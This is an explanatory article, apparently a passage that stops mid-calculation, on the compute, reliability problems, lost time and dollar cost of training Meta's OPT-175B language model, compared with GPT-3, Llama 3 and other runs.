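# Training Meta's OPT-175B: compute, lost time, dollar cost and carbon

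## The training run and how much computation it took

Meta AI, the artificial-intelligence research group of Facebook's parent company, trained the large language model OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022 and released it in May 2022. The model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training improves these predictions by adjusting numbers called parameters. OPT-175B has 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and which outsiders could use only through a paid service.

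In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to reproduce GPT-3's size and rough performance, and they reused most of its architecture and settings. They compared the two models on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on ten tasks and worse on three. With worked examples, its average score was somewhat lower than GPT-3's.

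OPT-175B stood out for how Meta released it. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI offered the trained parameters, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied for them. Smaller models of the same family were free to download. Meta also published the training code and a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded problems and how they responded. By late July 2022, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access and 668 had received it.

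### The set-up

The usual unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Processor speed is given here in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 GB of memory, in 124 servers, or hosts, of eight GPUs each. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to 147 TFLOP/s per GPU.

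The training corpus held about 180 billion tokens of mostly English text, including books, news, Reddit threads and parts of the Pile, a public collection. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 passes through the corpus. Training updated the parameters after each batch of 2 million tokens, for a total of about 150,000 updates.

A model of this size doesn't fit on a single A100. The parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each. The optimizer, which computes each update, stores two more four-byte numbers per parameter, adding 1,400 GB. Meta combined two methods of dividing the load. With sharding, each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and the optimizer's numbers, and fetches other slices from other GPUs when a layer needs them. Different groups of GPUs work on different parts of the batch. With tensor parallelism, which Meta took from NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM*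 (2019), several GPUs share each matrix multiplication within a layer.

Both methods make the GPUs spend time exchanging data, and sharding alone scales badly. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) tested sharding alone on a model of GPT-3's size with a fixed batch size, and the speed per GPU fell from 144 TFLOP/s on 384 A100s to 44 on 1,536. They suggested that adding tensor parallelism might help, and Meta's speed of 147 TFLOP/s per GPU on 992 GPUs supports this. They preferred pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs, but Meta didn't use it.

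### Two counts of the same work

The common rule for training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which finds out how each parameter should change, costs twice that. Two plus four is six, and for OPT-175B:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

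The calculation must use the 300 billion tokens that the model processed. Using the 180 billion in the corpus would give too low a result, because processing a text a second time takes as much computation as the first.

In its final update on the run, published with the code, Meta reported 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP, 37% more than the estimate based on 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The difference is probably due to activation recomputation. The backward pass needs each layer's intermediate results, called activations, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Engineers can instead store a few and rerun the forward pass to regenerate the rest. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which brings the factor to 8 and the estimated total to 4.20 × 10²³ FLOP.

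That is close to Meta's figure but not equal to it. Narayanan and colleagues give a fuller formula, and state that it includes the extra forward pass. For a model with l layers of width h (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token), sequences of s tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the FLOP per token come to:

96 × l × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh)

Their appendix derives the FLOP count from the fact that multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOP. In one layer, the forward pass for one token needs 24h² FLOP for multiplications by the layer's parameters and 4sh for attention, the step that relates the token to the others in its sequence. Training runs the forward pass twice, and the backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, so both terms are multiplied by four. Turning the last layer's output into a prediction over the vocabulary adds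 6hV.

OPT-175B has 96 layers of width 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. With the vocabulary of 51,200 that Narayanan and colleagues use (OPT's is slightly smaller, which makes no visible difference), the terms are:

| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by the layers' parameters | 96 × 96 × 12,288² | 1.392 × 10¹² |
| Attention | 16 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.039 × 10¹² |
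| Prediction over the vocabulary | 6 × 12,288 × 51,200 | 0.004 × 10¹² |
| Sum | | 1.434 × 10¹² |

Over 300 billion tokens that makes 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. An agreement to three digits leaves little doubt that Meta counted this way.

Without the repeated forward pass, the total is 3.23 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly above the 6 × rule's figure because the rule ignores attention. About a quarter of the arithmetic that Meta's GPUs performed was therefore repetition to save memory. NVIDIA later put GPT-3 at 2.20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per sequence of 2,048 tokens without recomputation in its software catalogue, or 3.22 × 10²³ for the full 300 billion tokens. Recomputation was normal at the time, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) called it "an immense tax" on the training of DeepMind's model Gopher.

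### What 147 TFLOP/s means

Utilization is a training run's speed as a share of the processor's peak. Meta's figure of 147 TFLOP/s per GPU is 47% of the 312 TFLOP/s peak, but it includes the repeated work. The arithmetic that the model strictly required ran at about 110 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 35% utilization.

| Count | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s per GPU | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.15 × 10²³ | 108 | 35% |
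| Full formula, no recomputation | 3.23 × 10²³ | 110 | 35% |
| Full formula with recomputation | 4.30 × 10²³ | 147 | 47% |

The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the same result using tokens per second. An A100 running at its peak with nothing to recompute could train a model of this shape on about 289 tokens a second. At 147 TFLOP/s and 1.434 × 10¹² FLOP per token, Meta's GPUs each processed 102.5 tokens a second, or 35% of that rate.

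Engineers call the higher percentage hardware FLOP utilization and the lower one model FLOP utilization. Model FLOP utilization is the better guide to how well a run went because, as *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) points out, extra recomputation can raise the hardware figure without making training faster.

Current practice follows that reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out recomputation and reports 21% of peak throughput in steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300. The comparable figure for OPT-175B is 35%, but the difference is little evidence of either team's skill. The B300's peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work per GPU, more than four times what Meta got from an A100.

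*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, with no recomputation. Meta's figure of 4.30 × 10²³ for OPT-175B is 37% higher because it includes recomputation. OPT-175B copied GPT-3's size and was trained on the same number of tokens, so their totals are nearly equal when counted the same way. The 3.14 × 10²³ figure does not show how many operations OpenAI's processors actually performed. The same list has Gopher at 5.46 × 10²³ and Google's PaLM at about 2.5 × 10²⁴, also by the 6 × rule, and the comparable figure for OPT-175B is 3.15 × 10²³.

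### The claim of a 17% lead over NVIDIA

In its announcement, Meta AI described 147 TFLOP/s as roughly 17% higher than what NVIDIA's researchers had published for similar hardware, but it did not name the publication. The 17% does not match the obvious candidate, a paper by Narayanan and colleagues. They reached 140 TFLOP/s with a GPT-3-sized model on 1,024 A100s, and 147 is only 5% more.

NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives a figure that does fit. Training the 530-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA built with Microsoft, ran at 126 TFLOP/s per GPU on 280 servers (2,240 A100s), and 147/126 is 1.17. Judging from the arithmetic, Meta probably had this figure in mind.

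The two speeds are at least based on the same method of counting FLOP. NVIDIA reports that a batch of 1,920 sequences takes 60.1 seconds on those 2,240 GPUs. For a model with 105 layers and a width of 20,480, the formula with recomputation gives 1.69 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per batch, or 126 TFLOP/s per GPU at that pace.

As a comparison of engineering, though, this overstates Meta's advantage, and a 5% lead is a fairer description. The NVIDIA system trained a model three times as large on more than twice as many GPUs, and NVIDIA had published better results elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues measured 159 TFLOP/s for a model of 530 billion parameters, also on 2,240 A100s. For a model of GPT-3's size, they measured 149 TFLOP/s on 768 GPUs and 141 on 1,536, and Meta's 147 on 992 falls between the two. Meta's code was about as fast as the best published system for a model of that size, and it didn't use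 pipeline parallelism.

### From FLOP to days

Dividing the computation by the speed gives the time. The two have to come from the same count:

4.30 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 147 × 10¹² FLOP per second = 2.93 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, or about 812,500 GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The operation count without recomputation gives practically the same answer as the count with it if the speed used is 110 TFLOP/s. Dividing the count without recomputation, 3.15 × 10²³, by 147 TFLOP/s, the speed that includes recomputation, wrongly gives 595,000 GPU-hours, or 25 days on 992 GPUs, which is more than a week too short.

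812,500 GPU-hours take 33 days on 1,024 GPUs and 34 days on 992. In April 2021, about half a year before Meta began, Narayanan and colleagues forecast 34 days for a GPT-3-sized model on 1,024 A100s, using the 8 × rule and their own figure of 140 TFLOP/s.

Accounts of OPT-175B give two GPU counts, 1,024 and 992, and both are correct. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes built around the logbook, the team had 1,024 GPUs (128 hosts) for three months. The paper's figure of 992 covers the 124 hosts that worked on the model at one time. The other four were presumably spares, since the engineers kept having to replace failed machines. The counts differ by only 3%, so the choice between them has little effect on estimates of the run's length. It affects the bill slightly more, because a reserved GPU costs money even when idle.

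The course notes also use 33 days as the length of the training, though the real run took about two months. The 33-day figure assumes that 1,024 GPUs never stop and always run at 147 TFLOP/s each, the highest speed Zhang and colleagues report.

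## What the logbook shows about lost time

Hardware failures and instability stretched training from an ideal 33 days to about two months. The order of events comes from two secondary sources. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote entries from the logbook, and *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial minutes of a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper.

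### False starts, run 11 and run 12

Meta gave the project five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months. Since training needed 33 days, the engineers had roughly two months to design and tune the model. They first tested code, settings and datasets on a smaller model, in what they called "kitchen-sink" runs, and found serious problems in the data. Zhang and colleagues dropped some parts of the Pile because those texts tended to cause gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

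The engineers made about ten false starts in the first month. They took their settings from other work at their lab and then changed them one after another. They reduced weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters towards zero), moved closer to the values published for GPT-3, and adjusted the limit on the size of the gradient. They often went back to the earlier setting. They also found a bug in their tensor-parallel code that had made some of the tuning runs worthless.

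Settings that worked in small models did not always suit the large one, and properly comparing them at full size would have used up the three months. Zhang wrote in the abstract of a later talk, which Fu circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023), that such experimentation looks "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice. According to Teague's minutes, the engineers made most decisions by debate.

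About a month in, the team combined its best guesses into run 11, the first attempt at the full training. Interruptions and instability soon followed. The engineers tightened the limit on the gradient, replaced the GELU activation function with the simpler ReLU, and let the model learn its own representation of word positions. They also realized they needed a few spare GPUs to replace broken ones. After watching the live measurements, they abandoned run 11 and started again.

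Run 12, which produced the released model, was a chain of restarts. Each continued from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's numbers), sometimes with new settings. One logbook entry mentions a restart labelled 12.52a, so the numbering probably passed fifty. Training became unstable again during this run. The team also trained a 66-billion-parameter model, which was even less stable than the larger one and needed several restarts of its own.

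### What happened when a machine failed

Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced over 100 hosts in two months. Zhang and colleagues estimate that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically.

A failure starts with a single fault, such as a GPU that stops responding. All 992 GPUs exchange data during every update, so the other 991 have to wait. If the software detects the fault, it restarts the job automatically. Otherwise, an engineer pauses the run and runs diagnostic tests to find the bad host. The engineer then removes that host from the job, adds a replacement and resumes from the last checkpoint. Logbook entries from different incidents match these steps: "Node failure at ~1950 steps", "We need to swap out 68." and "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI".

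After the restart, the GPUs have to repeat every update since the checkpoint. At full speed an update took about 20 seconds. A failure 1,950 updates after the last checkpoint would therefore have destroyed nearly 11 hours of work. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time as well. A standard formula, the Young/Daly model, gives the best compromise:

interval between checkpoints = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

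With a failure every 14 hours and a save lasting one minute (an assumed value), the best interval is about 41 minutes.

The figure of 14 hours comes from adding the two kinds of restart. That makes 105 failures in 62 days:

62 × 24 hours ÷ 105 ≈ 14 hours between failures

992 GPUs × 14.2 hours ≈ 14,000 GPU-hours per failure

This failure rate is uncertain, partly because Zhang and colleagues did not count the automatic restarts. They estimated them by subtracting the 35 manual restarts from the number of replaced hosts, which assumes one host per restart. If engineers sometimes removed several hosts at once, there were fewer failures than this rate implies. The calculation also treats the GPUs as working for all 62 days. If only the 812,500 GPU-hours of the ideal run count as working time, the rate rises to one failure per 7,700 GPU-hours.

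### Why the training kept diverging

The other main problem was loss divergence, in which the loss (the model's prediction error) suddenly rises and does not come down by itself.

The number format is part of the explanation. Meta stored the model's parameters in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504 and whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Many gradients are smaller than that and would become zero. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor, called the loss scale, before the backward pass. This multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which the software divides out before updating the parameters.

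If a gradient becomes too large for the format, the software skips that update and lowers the scale, usually by half. After a period without overflows, it raises the scale again, so in healthy training the scale moves up and down. If the gradients keep growing, though, the next update also overflows and the software halves the scale again. Twenty halvings in a row reduce it by a factor of about a million.

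A scale falling towards zero was a sign that the gradients were out of control. Zhang and colleagues saw it alongside loss divergence and a jump in the size of the last layer's activations. According to Teague's minutes, trouble with the scale often came first, which made it a useful warning. The engineers used these signs to choose restart points, so they went back to a checkpoint where the scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

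They also changed the training while it was under way:

| Change | Intended effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, with a restart from an earlier checkpoint | Smaller changes to the parameters at each update | The run recovered and continued |
| Gradient clipping at 0.3 instead of 1.0 | A tighter cap on the gradient, so that one bad batch does less damage | Stability improved early in training |
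| Plain SGD instead of the AdamW optimizer | Updates without AdamW's running averages of past gradients | Progress soon stalled, and the team went back to AdamW |
| Resetting the loss scale | A fresh start for the scale after a collapse | Some divergences ended, others did not |
| A newer version of NVIDIA's Megatron code | Improved software | Activations came under less pressure, and training ran faster |

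The evidence is best for lowering the learning rate, which the engineers did repeatedly and which clearly affected the model's error on held-out text. For the other changes, the only evidence is what happened in one run, with no parallel run that kept the setting unchanged.

Training in bfloat16 might have avoided some of these problems. The A100 supports this format, which also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range of values at lower precision, and usually needs no loss scale. In her talk, Zhang called not using it an oversight. It is less certain that bfloat16 would have prevented the divergences, since activations that grow without limit cause problems in any format.

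### The productive share

Training began on November 5, 2021 and ended on January 6, 2022, which makes 63 calendar days. Zhang has given the length as 56 days. The missing week may be run 11, if her count begins with run 12. The productive share is the ideal time divided by the real time:

33 ÷ 56 = 59%

33 ÷ 63 = 52%

With the 34 ideal days that 992 GPUs need, the result is 61% or 54%.

The GPUs' uptime must have been at least this figure, and was probably a good deal higher, because the calculation leaves out three kinds of running time. GPUs repeated updates after a failure. They performed updates that the team later discarded when it went back to a checkpoint from before a divergence. They must also have run below their top speed of 147 TFLOP/s for part of the run, because the newer Megatron made training faster partway through.

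At an average of 130 TFLOP/s, the same computation would have taken 37 days even without interruptions. One slow host can cause this because the others wait for it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which slow machines delayed 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, by an average of 35%.

How much of the loss was due to hardware? If failures had caused all 23 to 30 lost days, each of the 105 would have cost five to seven hours. That is possible: *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) puts the cost of stopping, diagnosing and resuming at several hours to days. A formula from Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, suggests a lower figure for a well-run cluster. If saving checkpoints takes little time and there is no queue for machines, then:

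useful share ≈ 1 − (restart time + half the checkpoint interval) ÷ time between failures

With a half-hour restart, a checkpoint every two hours and a failure every 14.2 hours, 89% of the time is useful training. Over 62 days, the run would lose only about seven days.

Lablup's measurements of another cluster give a less optimistic estimate. A failure there destroyed about one hour of work on average, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours after an automatic recovery and 3.3 hours after a manual one. At those rates, OPT's 70 automatic and 35 manual restarts would have lost about 350 hours, or 15 days. Hardware failures would then explain half to two thirds of the lost time, and divergences and slow running would explain the rest. This estimate is rough at best, because the figures come from different machines four years later and medians don't reflect the length of the longest outages.

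A firmer split would require a continuous record of tokens per second and, for every stop, the time of the fault, its cause, the last checkpoint, the time new updates began, and whether the team kept those updates. Few teams have all of this. Kokolis and colleagues, who studied Meta's clusters, wrote that they had no reliable way to track repeated work or restart time at scale.

### How later runs compare

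Dividing GPU-hours by interruptions puts clusters of different sizes on one scale. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs:

54 × 24 × 16,384 ÷ 419 ≈ 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption

Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of these, a rate of one per 65,000 GPU-hours. OPT's hardware failed four to five times as often.

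Other sources give rates in different units. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 and 2.34 failures per 1,000 host-days on two Meta clusters of A100s. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) has one to two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, an open model of about OPT's size that a research collaboration trained a few months after it. Lablup found one abnormal stop per 56.2 hours of training for Solar Open, a model of 102 billion parameters on 60 hosts. For a Meta run on 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the rates convert as follows:

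| Run or cluster | GPUs | What counts as an interruption | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | Hardware failure | 14,000 |
| BLOOM | 384 A100 | GPU failure | 32,000–65,000 |
| Meta research cluster 1 | 16,000 A100 | Job failure traced to infrastructure | 30,000 |
| Meta research cluster 2 | 8,000 A100 | Job failure traced to infrastructure | 82,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | Any unexpected interruption | 51,000 |
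| Solar Open | 480 B200 | Any abnormal stop | 27,000 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU run | 32,000 | Any interruption | 83,000 |

Kokolis and colleagues also state that jobs on 1,024 GPUs fail every 7.9 hours on average, which would make OPT's 14 hours better than average. But the 7.9-hour figure is inconsistent with their own failure rate, which gives an interval of 29 hours.

OPT has the worst failure rate in the table, but the rates don't improve steadily over time. BLOOM ran on the same type of GPU in the same year and had far fewer failures, although its count excludes faults in parts of the machines other than the GPUs. On Meta's first research cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 host-days over 11 months. OPT's rate was 13.7, comparable to a bad month on that cluster. New equipment also seems to be a risk. Solar Open used B200s soon after their introduction, and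 the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained on a brand-new cluster, cites the cluster's newness as a likely cause of faulty GPUs.

Recovery has improved more clearly than the hardware. Llama 3 spent over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and Meta's 32,000-GPU run spent 95 to 97%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% for a ByteDance system on 9,600 GPUs. OPT's 52 to 59% is a stricter measure because it also counts slow running as a loss, but slow running alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If OPT's GPUs had done useful work 90% of the time, their average speed would have been below 100 TFLOP/s, about two thirds of the best.

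Automation has taken over most of the routine work that OPT's engineers did by hand. Llama 3 needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, on 16 times as many GPUs, while OPT needed at least 35 manual restarts. Meta's research clusters check every host every five minutes, remove those with serious faults and put the interrupted job back in the queue. ByteDance's system looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient, while OPT's engineers had to watch graphs for much of the day to spot them. Smaller teams don't always have such tools. Salamandra's engineers resubmitted every interrupted job by hand. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week, which its engineers handled by swapping in machines from a reserve of four hosts.

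Of the 12 series of automatic retries that Lablup examined, eight failed, mostly because of software or network faults that a restart could not fix. In one series, the retries failed 30 times in a row.

Loss divergence has become less of a problem in at least some runs, though not because of automation. Meta saw few sudden rises in loss while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct divergence. It credits the training recipe, which used smaller batches early on for stability.

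Numerical faults in the hardware are still hard to find because a defective processor can return wrong results without reporting an error. The damage may appear only later, when engineers evaluate the model. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven hosts. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. To find such hosts, Meta built a single-host version of the training that gives identical results every time, so any difference between two checkpoints indicates a fault.

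## What the training cost in dollars

Meta appears never to have published a dollar total for OPT-175B, so all available figures are estimates. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) wanted to check their cost estimates against what developers actually paid. For OPT-175B, they had to calculate the "true" cost themselves by multiplying an hourly price by a number of hours.

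The hourly price comes from a remark in the logbook, which *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." This almost certainly refers to the whole cluster. Divided among 1,024 GPUs, it comes to:

$2,500 ÷ 1,024 = $2.44 per GPU-hour

That is a believable rental price, since Google charged about $2.90 an hour for an A100 in 2022, before discounts. Meta did rent its GPUs. According to Microsoft's *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation*, it trained OPT-175B on A100s in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But the engineers may have rounded the figure, and it could be a list price rather than Meta's contract price.

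### Three totals from one price

The total depends mostly on which hours to count.

| Period | Hours | Cost at $2,500 an hour | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 days | 792 | $1.98 million | Training at full speed without interruption |
| 62 days | 1,488 | $3.72 million | The final run as it happened, including failures and restarts |
| 92 days | 2,208 | $5.52 million | The three months for which the team had the GPUs, including tuning and false starts |

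The $5.5 million figure is probably closest to what Meta spent on the project, because it includes idle time, on the assumption that Meta paid for all 1,024 GPUs throughout. The $2 million figure is better for comparing OPT-175B with other models, because most published estimates are also for an uninterrupted run. The lost time cost $1.74 million (the difference between $3.72 million and $1.98 million), nearly as much as the training.

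All three totals exclude salaries, data collection and preparation, and any storage that Microsoft billed separately. They also exclude evaluation of the finished model, except for any the team did within the three months. The 33-day and 62-day totals also exclude the earlier experiments.

Salaries are the easiest of these costs to estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the median cost of a research employee at $330,000 a year, including shares and taxes. At that rate, five engineers would cost about $410,000 for three months. This is a minimum, because other people worked on the data, the evaluation and the paper. Cottier and colleagues found that staff made up 29 to 49% of development costs across four models, including OPT-175B. That share is high partly because they count staff time up to publication, and partly because they value the hardware at much less than a cloud provider would charge.

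### Cottier's 2022 estimate

Ben Cottier, the first author of that paper, had already estimated the cost in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, a research organization:

| Model | Final run (90% interval) | All compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| GPT-3 | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $49 million ($15–130 million) |

His general formula was:

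cost = FLOP × price per FLOP × discount factor ÷ utilization × multiplier for experiments

The price per FLOP is what a cloud provider charges for a GPU, divided by the operations the GPU could perform at its peak speed. The discount factor is 1 for a customer who pays the full on-demand price and 0.63 for one who commits to Google for a year. Cottier assumed a factor of 0.3 for a company that owns its hardware. The multiplier covers experiments, tests and failed runs. Cottier set it at 3, with a range of 2 to 5, based on one expert's opinion and his own intuition.

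Google's on-demand price for the A100 came to $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ FLOP. With Meta's operation count and 47% utilization, the final run would cost:

4.30 × 10⁸ × $0.0026 ÷ 0.47 = $2.4 million

With the one-year discount, it would cost $1.5 million. These two results are close to the ends of Cottier's interval, so uncertainty about the discount would be enough to explain the interval's width.

At the logbook's price, the same work costs $1.98 million, which is inside Cottier's interval and about 16% above his central estimate. This agreement supports only his price, because both calculations take their GPU-hours from Meta's published speed and FLOP count, and neither includes the lost time. The two prices may not be fully independent either. Cottier's intervals usually run from 0.4 to 2.7 times the central estimate, but the one for OPT-175B is far narrower. He may have had better evidence for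 this model, possibly including the logbook, which was public by then.

The $6 million estimate for all compute is better supported. Meta's engineers had the GPUs for 92 days to complete 33 days' worth of training, a ratio of 2.8 that doesn't depend on the hourly price. This is close to Cottier's threefold multiplier, although much of the extra time went to failures in the final run rather than to experiments. His central estimates for all compute are more than three times those for the final runs, presumably because he combined whole ranges of values that extend further upwards than downwards.

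Cottier and colleagues later lowered the multiplier to 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4. They relied partly on Meta's estimate that experiments and downtime roughly doubled the project's carbon emissions. Multiplying $1.98 million by 2.2 gives $4.4 million, with a range of $2.4 million to $7.9 million.

### Why GPT-3 looks seven times as expensive

OPT-175B needed about as much useful computation as GPT-3, so the sevenfold gap between OPT-175B's $1.7 million and GPT-3's $12 million must come from the cost of each operation. Cottier attributed most of the gap to hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, the A100's predecessor. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 TFLOP/s and 32 GB of memory, while an A100 has 312 TFLOP/s and 80 GB, yet Google charged similar prices for both in 2022. Cottier concluded that an A100 could be up to six times as efficient.

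Splitting the gap into its parts gives the A100 somewhat less credit. Its peak speed is 2.5 times as high. Cottier later added that utilization had also differed, at 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B. The 47% includes recomputation, and the comparable figure is probably 35%, or 1.7 times GPT-3's. At 21% utilization, GPT-3 would have taken about 3.3 million V100-hours, so $12 million works out at $3.60 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.09 for OPT-175B. That is another factor of 1.7:

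2.5 (peak speed) × 1.7 (utilization) × 1.7 (price per GPU-hour) ≈ 7

Peak speed is the largest factor. The bigger memory helps mainly by raising utilization, since a model spread over fewer GPUs needs less communication, so counting memory as a separate gain would count some of the benefit twice. The gap is also uncertain. If we compare opposite ends of the two intervals, GPT-3's final run could have cost anywhere from 2 to 22 times as much as OPT-175B's.

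### Renting and owning

Cottier and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute Epoch AI, give two more figures for OPT-175B's final run. One is $1.5 million at cloud prices and the other $700,000 for an owner of the hardware. Epoch AI also lists the lower figure in its table of training costs. With the same 812,500 GPU-hours, the estimates differ only in the price of an hour:

| Estimate | Implied price per GPU-hour | Cost of the uninterrupted run |
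|---|---|---|
| Logbook price | $2.44 | $1.98 million |
| Cottier (2022) | $2.09 | $1.7 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, renting | $1.85 | $1.5 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, owning | $0.86 | $0.7 million |

They normally use the rental price for a three-year commitment, because they saw from cloud companies' quotes that large customers can negotiate well below the list price.

The ownership figure is the value that the hardware loses while it trains the model, plus electricity. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server raises that by a factor of 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, to roughly $30,600 per GPU. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. By November 2021, each GPU's share of the cluster was therefore worth about $20,600. The 812,500 GPU-hours come to 92.8 GPU-years:

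$20,600 × 92.8 × 0.322 ≈ $616,000

The 0.322 is the yearly depreciation rate at the start of training (0.14 × ln 10). Electricity averages 9% of the total in their data, so including it would bring the sum to about $680,000.

A rental price also has to cover the provider's buildings, staff and unsold hours, plus a profit. An owner avoids the profit margin but needs far more money at the start, about $31 million for 1,024 GPUs at these prices. The ownership method also leaves out the cost of idle time, even though hardware loses value when idle. Over the full 62 days, the hardware would have lost nearly $1.2 million in value.

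Because Meta rented its GPUs, the $700,000 ownership estimate is a poor guide to its bill and is closer to what Microsoft's hardware would have cost for an uninterrupted run. Cottier and colleagues compared both estimates with a true cost of $1.98 million and found the rental estimate 25% too low and the ownership estimate 65% too low. But that "true" cost assumes 793.5 hours of training, which is 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP divided by the top speed of 1,024 GPUs. The rental estimate is 60% below the $3.72 million cost for 62 days.

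The choice of method matters even more for GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates $1.1 million for the final run by spreading the purchase price of the GPUs over two years. An outside estimate at cloud prices was $4.6 million. It assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour instead of $0.52 and 25% utilization instead of 35%, which together explain a factor of four. Published figures for the same run range from $1.1 million to Cottier's $12 million, a factor of eleven.

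The cost gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B is smaller when both are priced on hardware their developers own. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-3's whole development cost $4 million. Applying their multiplier of 2.2 gives about $1.5 million for OPT-175B, so by these estimates GPT-3 cost less than three times as much.

### What the money bought

Meta got a model of GPT-3's size that outside researchers could examine directly, but people disagree about whether it is as good as GPT-3. Cottier at first classed OPT-175B as a successful replication because of its benchmark scores. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. Cottier accepted that he had missed evidence and wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not call it a successful replication.

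The evidence that OPT-175B was worse than GPT-3 consists of conversations and posts online, and people trying GPT-3 in 2022 were using a version that OpenAI had changed since 2020. Cottier thought this mattered little, because Meta had mostly compared its model with the scores published in 2020. That reasoning applies to the benchmarks but not to users' impressions. The benchmark comparison is also uncertain in places, because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's result on MultiRC, a reading test, and found its published scores on WiC, a test of word meanings, questionable. If the doubters are right, OPT-175B was not simply a cheaper GPT-3, and the dollar comparison is only between two training runs of the same size.

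The same money could also have gone further. In March 2022, two months after the run ended, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the middle term is 0.06 and the last 0.25, for a loss of about 2.00. The last term is so much larger because the model had too little data for its size. Cottier looked for the cheapest combination with the same predicted loss and found 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

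6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion = 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

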